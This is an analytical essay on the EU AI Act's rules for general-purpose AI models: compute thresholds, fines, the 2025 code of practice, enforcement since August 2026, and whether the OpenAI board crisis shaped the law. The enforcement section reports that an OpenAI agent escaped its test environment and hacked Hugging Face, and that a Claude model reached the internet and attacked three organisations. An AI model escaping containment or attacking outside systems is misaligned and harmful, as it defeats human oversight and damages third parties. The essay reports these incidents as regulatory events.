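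*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the procedure in Article 52. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so many should have to give notice before training ends. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. If the Commission itself has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

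The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the added duties. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and guard against attacks on the model and the computers that hold it.

Unlike Spain's October plan, Article 55 lets a company test its own model and does not mention auditors.

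### How much computation is 10^25 operations?

A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of the computation that a training run needs:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

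Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 37 percent below the threshold, so the law would not presume that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer would cross the threshold by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens, or by training a model of about 111 billion parameters on the same data. Under the threshold of 10^26 that Spain suggested on 28 November, a model trained on that data could have had up to about 1.1 trillion parameters.

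The rule of thumb covers the main training run, but the Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, so a developer close to the threshold also has to consider later training stages.

In December 2023 the Commission said that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It named no European model. Mistral's first model had only 7 billion parameters, and Mistral would have had to train it on about 238 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. By the Commission's account, the strictest tier would have covered one or two American companies at the end of 2023, although the French and German governments had presented it as a threat to European start-ups. The two governments could still object that a successful European company would eventually reach the threshold.

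The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, although France had asked for a reassessment when it approved the law in February 2024. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation, but it can miss a model that achieves the same ability with less. The Commission can partly address this gap by designating models individually.

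### The AI Office and the fines

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act now treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the AI Office is not an independent regulator.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties, gave misleading information, ignored an order, or refused the Commission access to a model. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

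The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. A start-up with €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its annual turnover, although the law requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

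The Commission must also take into account any commitments a provider has made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify how much they should count.

### From the November draft to the final law

The table compares the final rules with the four main proposals from November 2023.

| | Spanish drafts, 5 and 7 November | Non-paper, 18 November | Commission's compromise, 19 November | Council mandate, as drafted on 28 November | Final law |
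|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All foundation models, with a stricter tier | All foundation models, without tiers | All GPAI models, with a stricter tier | All GPAI models; stricter tier above 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | All GPAI models; stricter tier above 10^25 operations; partial open-source exemption |
| Duties for all models | Documentation and copyright compliance | Model card | Model card | Documentation, information for customers, copyright, training summary, detectable AI content | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, training summary |
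| Added duties for the top tier | Registration, risk assessment, red-teaming | None | Monitoring, with details in codes | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same, plus evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Enforcement | Commission, with access to models | Governance body could check model cards | Codes to guide compliance | Developers follow an approved code or prove compliance another way | Commission, with access to models; codes optional |
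| Sanctions | Commission could impose them | None at first | None mentioned | No separate fine known | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

On coverage, the final law kept Spain's two tiers, although the three governments had rejected them and Parliament had not asked for them in June. It also gave Mistral and other open-source developers an exemption that was not in Parliament's text.

**Duties for all models.** Parliament got most of what it wanted on transparency, and the requirement to summarize training content applies to more models than it did under Parliament's own mandate. But Parliament lost a more important duty from its June text, which would have made *every* provider look for foreseeable harms and reduce them. The duty to make AI-generated content detectable moved to Article 50, which covers AI systems.

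Parliament restored the testing requirement that Spain had dropped in late November. The final law also included a second tier of rules, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed.

The final law also adopted central enforcement, which Spain had proposed in October. Parliament would have left most enforcement to national authorities.

**Sanctions.** Parliament won on the principle that developers could be fined, but the maximum fine is fairly low. The general maximum had been 6 percent of turnover in the Council's 2022 text and 7 percent in Parliament's. The three governments had asked for an initial period without sanctions, and developers got a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine them. Unlike the non-paper's observation period, that year had a fixed end. EU laws often take effect in stages, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the non-paper.

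### Did Parliament prevail, or were the rules hollowed out?

Supporters of the first reading can point to the central dispute of November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted codes instead of legal duties. The final law imposes legal duties, gives an authority the power to examine models, and provides for fines. All of these apply even if a company declines to sign a code.

The second interpretation compares the final law with Parliament's June mandate. Under these articles, most developers now have to write documentation and respect copyright, but they need not make their models safer. The duties for the top tier are short and general, so a code has to explain what an adequate evaluation or risk assessment is. Developers can help draft that code, and if its standards are low, the legal duty may require little in practice.

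The first reading better describes the rules for the most powerful models, and the second is more convincing for models below the threshold. But Parliament's negotiators had accepted that division in October, before the three governments objected, so the non-paper can't fully explain it. The claim about codes is weaker. The Commission has to judge whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the law allowed it to impose common rules if companies failed to produce an adequate code by August 2025, so they had little to gain from stalling.

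Article 69 of the draft, which the governments had cited as part of the non-paper's legal model, became Article 95 of the final Act. Its voluntary codes of conduct still do not affect the duties of model developers.

### The Code of Practice of July 2025

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, but the code did not appear until 10 July. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code with contributions from many interested groups. In November 2023 Parliament had demanded that small companies, civil society and academics write the codes, but the Act only allows such groups to "support the process".

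The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The transparency chapter includes a form where developers can record the information the law requires. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few companies with models in the top tier.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate. A company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the law. This should give the company less paperwork and more certainty than designing its own method would.

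Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought for lighter rules in 2023, also signed the detailed code in 2025. The legal duties behind it applied to them by then anyway, so their signatures don't show that they had changed their minds.

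Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta may have a point if the code goes further than the Act, because companies then have to choose between extra commitments and an uncertain approval process. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

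Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has the same duties as OpenAI under the AI Act and loses only the easiest way of showing that it meets them. It would have had no duties after refusing a voluntary code like the one some observers read into the non-paper.

The code may influence companies that reject it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the AI Office's approach firsthand. If he is right, the AI Office will still compare a company's work with the code if the company doesn't sign.

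### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The AI Office also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. In their non-paper, the three governments had proposed a similar way for companies to report breaches of the code of conduct. Such a report can now lead to an investigation with legal consequences.

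The first serious test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out tasks by itself) escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A Claude model reached the internet during a test and attacked three other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

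*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each company had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. External evaluation is therefore part of supervision, even though Article 55 does not require outside testers.

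In early December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

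The Commission may have trouble proving that the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubted in October that the Commission could act.

The text gives the Commission some room to disagree. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2 also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it is hard to describe an agent's escape from a closed test as a real-world test the company chose to run. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a serious gap, because a model can attack outside computers before anyone sells it.

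### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its main effects are to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, simplify documentation for smaller companies, and ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

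The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the only clear change to Articles 51 to 56 is who assesses codes of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board used to do this together, but now the Commission does it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission's edition of Article 101 marks no change to the fines. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

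The model rules are now enforceable, while many of the duties for high-risk uses will not apply until 2027 or 2028. France, Germany and Italy probably would not have chosen that order, since in 2023 they wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

### Company boards

Like the drafts of 2023, Articles 51 to 56 do not regulate company boards. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman in the same way today without breaking these articles.

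The code of practice deals more directly with company governance. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, including the board or another body that supervises management. They must give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy "risk culture". Examples in the chapter include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, telling them each year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

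OpenAI has signed this chapter, so the AI Office can ask whether somebody on its board is overseeing systemic risks. It cannot use the chapter to choose that person or keep them in the job. A worker who thinks the company is hiding a danger can now also go directly to the AI Office. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no EU regulator for AI models to turn to.

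## Did the OpenAI crisis change the outcome?

The OpenAI crisis probably did not change the AI Act's rules for foundation models in any important way. Spain and Parliament had proposed the main provisions before Sam Altman's dismissal on 17 November, and the compromise the Commission sent out two days after it was weaker than the earlier drafts. No negotiator is known to have changed position because of the crisis. It may still have slightly affected the details of the final deal, since so much of the bargaining took place in private.

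### How to test a claim about a single law

Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the crisis. Researchers who want to explain a single case often use process tracing instead. They work out what each rival explanation predicts about the events along the way, and then check those predictions against the record. A piece of evidence supports the claim that the crisis mattered only if it is likelier in a world where the crisis mattered than in one where it did not. In terms of odds:

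new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the crisis mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Brando Benifei's remark that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements, which Fortune (2023) republished from Reuters, is weak evidence that the crisis influenced the talks. He had defended binding rules since June, so he would probably have used the crisis as a convenient example either way. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, he might have had a 90 percent chance of saying this if the crisis mattered and an 80 percent chance if it did not. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the crisis mattered should then raise that estimate to about 11 percent.

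If a German minister had said that the OpenAI crisis changed his mind about codes of conduct, that would have been much stronger evidence. The chance of such an admission might be only 10 percent even if the crisis mattered, but it might be 0.5 percent if it didn't. Someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the crisis mattered should then raise that to about 69 percent. So who mentioned the crisis, and what they had said before, matters much more than how many people mentioned it.

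### The two sequences of events

| Date in 2023 | OpenAI | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | | Talks on foundation models stop |
| 15 November | | Spain is already mediating with the sceptical governments |
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman | |
| 18 November | | France, Germany and Italy circulate their non-paper |
| 19 November | The board chooses Emmett Shear | The Commission circulates its compromise |
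| 20 November | Microsoft hires Altman; nearly all staff threaten to leave | |
| 21 November | Altman agrees to return (22 November in Europe) | The three institutions discuss the Commission's text |
| 24 November | | Parliament accepts codes if legal duties back them |
| 27 November | | Spain tells Parliament it will not go beyond codes |
| 28 November | | Spain asks the ambassadors for a mandate that includes legal duties |
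| 29 November | Altman formally returns | |
| 1 December | | The ambassadors approve the mandate |
| 7 December | | Negotiators reach a provisional deal on models |
| 8 December | OpenAI names the law firm for its review | Negotiators agree on the whole Act |

The talks had begun to recover before Altman's dismissal, though the dates overlap enough that the crisis could have had an effect. On 15 November Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, again put the Act's chances at 50%. IAPP reported that day that Spain was looking for a solution Parliament could accept, and Dragoş Tudorache said Parliament's team had prepared scenarios for each of the main disputes.

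### Did anyone change position because of the crisis?

There is no known example of a government changing its position because of the crisis. France, Germany and Italy, the governments that mattered most, still did not support Spain's approach just before the ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe. Altman had secured his return more than a week earlier. On 5 December Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was still telling other ministers that the law was not quite mature.

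Germany and Italy gave up their resistance in early 2024. Bertuzzi reported that the reasons were coalition politics in Berlin and Italy's role in the G7, both unrelated to OpenAI.

After 17 November, the Commission and Parliament moved towards the three governments' position. The Commission offered codes of practice, and Parliament accepted them as part of a deal. If the crisis had made the negotiators distrust such codes, they should have become less willing to accept them.

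Benifei's own remarks come closest to showing a harder position. On 15 November he suggested that lawmakers could leave foundation models to later implementing acts, though he also said he did not want to postpone the rules. Six days later he demanded enforceable rules and cited OpenAI. The two positions are compatible because implementing acts are also binding, so his remarks do not show that the crisis changed his mind.

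It is unclear whether Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, supported binding rules for foundation models before the crisis. If a Dutch paper from October turns out to oppose them, her statement would be the best evidence that the crisis had an effect. If she already supported them, her statement would be about as weak as Benifei's as evidence.

### Did new provisions appear?

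Several elements of the final rules first appeared after 17 November, but they have more likely sources than the crisis.

- **Codes as a way to show compliance.** Spain had suggested a code for the most capable models in October, and the three governments wanted codes for all models.
- **Reports of serious incidents.** Spain's draft of 28 November required these from developers of the riskiest models. The Act already provided for such reports on AI systems in Article 62, to which Council of the European Union also refers.
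- **Energy reporting.** Parliament's mandate of June 2023 had already asked developers to work on energy efficiency.
- **The open-source exemption.** This made the law lighter for some developers. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) mentions lobbying for open source by President Macron and by LAION, a German non-profit.

The compute threshold has a particularly well-documented source in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, eighteen days before Altman's dismissal. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the original proposal, discussed the threshold with Samila (2024) in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* and said that the order "played a key role in our thinking". The order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for its main reporting duty, the same figure as in Spain's note of 28 November.

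Mazzini's account needs one correction. Spain had proposed measuring training computation on 17 October, before Biden signed the order, so the order probably provided a number and a respectable precedent for an existing idea. Mazzini's account also doesn't explain why the negotiators later chose 10^25.

The OpenAI crisis left no trace comparable to the one the three governments' proposal left in Spain's draft. That proposal centred on model cards. Ten days later, in a footnote to the draft's duty to document a model, officials reminded themselves to add a recital on model cards.

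Lawmakers who wanted to respond to the crisis could have required developers to tell the AI Office about a change of control, keep services running for business customers, or protect safety staff from dismissal. The Act's articles on general-purpose models contain none of these requirements. This is only moderate evidence that the crisis did not change the outcome, because the Act is mainly a product-safety law and had no obvious place for rules on who runs a company. The 2025 code of practice does cover board oversight and whistleblowers, but there is no known link between those passages and Altman's dismissal, and drafters could have taken them from ordinary corporate risk management.

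Spain did not mention OpenAI in its note to the ambassadors on 28 November, although it had to persuade reluctant governments and the crisis had ended less than a week earlier. It wrote that the Council and Parliament both wanted to share responsibility more fairly between the companies that build models and those that use them. It also argued that the AI Office would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models, and would become "an international reference point". Presidency notes rarely discuss the news, so an official could still have raised the crisis in person.

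### Which way did the drafts move?

The drafts at first became weaker after 17 November, though they should have become stricter if the crisis strengthened the case for binding rules. The Commission's compromise of 19 November kept two tiers but "weakens regulation overall", according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

This damages the theory less than it seems to. The Commission's officials had probably started work on the text before Altman's dismissal, so the text is weak evidence of what they thought of the crisis. They could have withheld or toughened it that weekend, but they knew almost nothing then about why the board had acted.

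Spain's refusal on 27 November to go beyond codes is better evidence, because it came after negotiators had ten days to think about the crisis. But Spain may have refused because it did not yet have the other governments' permission to offer more. At the least, the crisis had not led those governments to give permission by that date.

The texts then became stricter. Spain's note of 28 November added legal duties, and the deal of 7 December added adversarial testing and lowered the compute threshold. A supporter of the crisis theory could argue that negotiators took two weeks to learn from the events at OpenAI.

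This delayed effect is possible, but Parliament's demands are a simpler explanation for the same changes, because Parliament had wanted testing and energy measures since June. This looks like an ordinary negotiation: the Commission proposed lighter rules, Parliament asked for stricter ones, and they compromised as time ran out.

### What do insiders say in hindsight?

Mazzini, who has talked about the Act more than most of the officials involved, told Samila in the summer of 2024 that Parliament and the Council had added rules for foundation models because of ChatGPT. He said the negotiators then had to work out "very quickly" how to separate the two tiers.

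He was more critical in an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he blamed ChatGPT's arrival for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The terms of the Commission and Parliament were ending in 2024, and he said everyone wanted to pass a law quickly. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he complained that Parliament and the Council had kept adding to the law instead of refining it.

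None of these three accounts mentions the OpenAI crisis. The omission is fairly telling, because Mazzini thinks that alarm and haste produced a bad law, and five days of chaos at the world's best-known AI company, three weeks before the deal, would have been an excellent example. Silicon Continent illustrates the alarm of 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and a speech by the Commission's president about the risk of extinction.

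Roccia, the European managing director of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also looked for events that had shaped the law. She wrote in *A view from Brussels* in May 2026 that "knee-jerk reactions and event-driven positioning" had affected the negotiations, and her most important example was the launch of ChatGPT. She did not mention Altman's dismissal, but she was naming the event with the largest impact and may have thought of smaller ones.

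In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) calls the story that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators "incomplete". He has a point, since governments were arguing about general-purpose AI in 2021, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Parliament was debating it heavily by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT made an existing argument more urgent. The OpenAI crisis could in theory have done the same, but insiders, who readily credit ChatGPT, do not seem to credit the crisis.

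Other participants gave different explanations. In Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act* (2024), Zenner stresses the long preparatory work by experts. A year later, in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, he was more critical, saying, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." When the talks ended, Breton described the Act as a balance between safety and innovation and as a launchpad for European start-ups.

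Laura Caroli, who led the technical negotiations for Benifei, discussed the obstacles in a long podcast in 2024. The summary in IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations* does not mention OpenAI. Neither does the list of topics for Tudorache's interview in CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, which covers the Act's timetable, innovation, the AI Office and energy. These summaries are weak evidence, since a guest can easily bring up something the description leaves out. There is no known memoir or interview in which Benifei, Carme Artigas or Thierry Breton credits the crisis with changing the outcome.

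Insiders' silence is good evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a small one, which they would have been less likely to mention. Suppose that a large effect would have had an 80 percent chance of leading at least one insider to mention it by now. The silence should then reduce a 10 percent belief in a large effect to about 2 percent. For a small effect, the chance of a mention might be only 20 percent, and the same silence would reduce a 10 percent belief to about 8 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative.

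### What do researchers name as causes?

Researchers generally attribute the rules to ChatGPT, lobbying and conflicts between governments. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, begin their history with ChatGPT's unexpected popularity, then describe Parliament's response, the opposition of several governments and the long final trilogue. They do not include the OpenAI crisis. They list Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament, which is only partly right because Spain had written the tiered approach.

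*Comparative Global AI Regulation* mentions ChatGPT, Macron's support for Mistral, and lobbying by large technology companies and LAION, but its account of the EU negotiations does not mention the crisis either. The paper is a broad comparison of three jurisdictions and confuses the Council of ministers with the European Council of national leaders, so it is not a very reliable guide to who did what.

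The lawyer Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, traces the dispute to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not properly address these models. This helps explain why the institutions had so much to settle in the last weeks, but not why they settled it as they did.

Two student theses examine the bargaining more closely. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses process tracing to examine why the EU weakened its rules between June and December 2023. Wang attributes this to the influence of smaller European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Wang argues that they had better access to their governments than American companies did, provided information that officials found more credible, and shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

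Neither the abstract nor the table of contents of Wang's thesis mentions the OpenAI crisis. But Wang set out to explain why the rules became weaker, and people cited the crisis as a reason to strengthen them, so it was never an obvious explanation. Less of the weakening can also be attributed to the start-ups, because Parliament had accepted a tiered approach by 24 October, before the three governments' joint campaign, and the final deal was stricter than those governments wanted.

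*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, concludes that disputes between France and Germany produced the tiered framework. Its abstract does not mention the OpenAI crisis. France and Germany differed in their general approach to AI, but they signed the same paper on foundation models in November 2023, and Spain had proposed the tiers a month earlier. Haziyev's explanation therefore fits the Act as a whole better than it fits the rules for foundation models.

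### What explains the deal better?

Tudorache was already insisting in May 2023 that the institutions had to finish before the elections at the end of Parliament's term, according to Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional*. Bareis (2023) described 6 December as the intended finish for the same reason. German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* noted that by then there was no time for another trilogue that year, which put all sides under pressure. The deadline explains very well why the negotiators reached a deal in December, but it explains the deal's content less well, because a hurried Parliament could also have accepted codes without legal duties.

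Parliament's position also helps explain the outcome. Bertuzzi reported that Parliament was united in demanding binding rules, because it would not exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden to smaller companies. It had held that position since June, and the Act could not pass without its approval. The three governments therefore had to accept some legal duties or risk losing the whole law.

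**The threshold spared European companies.** In December 2023 experts thought that only GPT-4 met the threshold for the stricter tier, according to Verdict. This made the rules easier for France and Germany to accept. *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (tlevin, 2023) also fits this explanation. In November tlevin, an outsider to the negotiations who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, feared that France and Germany would remove the rules. In December he thought negotiators had found a way to put the costs on "the very most dangerous AIs". But the threshold did not satisfy France, which kept resisting until February and asked for it to be reassessed.

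Negotiators settled the rules on models before making the trade over policing and security that CEPA described, as IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* confirms. That trade probably did more to help the French government accept the finished law than to shape developers' duties.

**Expert campaigns.** The letters by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others appeared in late November, just before the texts became stricter. Their timing fits that change better than the timing of the crisis does, and they dealt directly with the disputed rules. Their influence is also hard to prove, though, because the signatories were supporting what Parliament already wanted and no negotiator is known to have credited the letters. A commenter on tlevin's article thought the campaigns had mattered but conceded that it was difficult to know the impact of any one of them.

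Parliament's red line and the deadline explain most of the result. The high threshold helps explain why the three governments eventually accepted it. All of these factors except the precise threshold were in place before 17 November, so the OpenAI crisis explains little of the outcome.

### Could the crisis have had an indirect effect?

The most plausible indirect effect is through press coverage. Journalists all over the world were writing about OpenAI when the three governments' non-paper leaked, and Silicon UK, for example, reported both stories together. A minister who wanted to defend self-regulation now had to do so while the press was covering a crisis at the most famous self-regulated AI company.

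The crisis may also have helped the expert campaigns. Gary Marcus signed a letter in favour of the tiered approach and, in a post quoted on AIPressRoom, linked it to the crisis at OpenAI. He wrote that the chaos "only serves to highlight the obvious", which also shows that he thought the case was already clear.

To change the law, the awkward publicity would also have had to make at least one sceptical government more flexible. Signs of that might have included a softer public statement, a leak about embarrassment in a ministry, or an official telling a reporter that codes had become harder to defend. Reporters obtained many of the confidential drafts in these talks, so such a sign had a fair chance of becoming public, but none is known. Only the first half of the indirect argument therefore has any support.

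The crisis could also have had the opposite effect by convincing governments that Europe urgently needed its own AI companies. France had the strongest interest in such companies, and its digital minister had tried to recruit Altman's team.

But the same standard of evidence applies here. France, Germany and Italy had called for light rules on 30 October and would probably have kept doing so without the crisis. The crisis may have made France more determined, but France's behaviour looks the same either way. The two indirect effects could also have cancelled each other out, leaving no visible change in the law despite some influence on the negotiators.

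### What if Altman had kept his job?

If OpenAI's board had waited until January 2024 to dismiss Sam Altman, France, Germany and Italy would almost certainly still have circulated their non-paper, since they already held the position and had very probably already drafted the text. The Commission would still have needed a compromise to restart the talks, and Parliament would still have refused to accept codes alone. The final trilogue would still have begun on 6 December, with the same people facing the same elections.

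Without the crisis, the law would most likely have been very similar, with two tiers, legal duties and codes as a way to show compliance. The details are harder to predict. In one long night, negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 operations and agreed to require adversarial testing. In a slightly different mood, they might have chosen 10^26 or a weaker duty to test.

The deal was not inevitable. Zenner gave it only even odds two days before the dismissal, so even a small influence could have mattered. But the crisis could have changed the outcome only by making one of the parties give way, and the known concessions all have other explanations.

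The answer depends on the effect in question. There is evidence that the crisis did not have some effects, but for others there is only a lack of evidence that it did.

| Possible effect of the crisis | Judgement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It produced the two tiers, the compute criterion or central enforcement | Ruled out | Evidence of no effect: Spain had proposed all three by 17 October |
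| It made a government or EU institution reverse its position | Very unlikely | Mostly evidence of no effect: the known changes went the other way or had other reasons |
| It decided whether there was a deal in December | Unlikely | Some evidence of no effect: the talks were recovering before 17 November and the deadline was older |
| It made the final duties slightly stricter | Possible, but probably not | No evidence of an effect: the decisive talks were private |
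| It made France more determined to protect its own AI companies | Possible | No evidence of an effect: France already wanted this |

Records from the national capitals could still change the last two judgements. The most useful would be the instructions that the French, German and Italian governments sent their ambassadors before the 1 December meeting. If one of these governments told its ambassador to accept legal duties because codes of conduct had become hard to defend after the OpenAI crisis, the case for an indirect effect would become strong.
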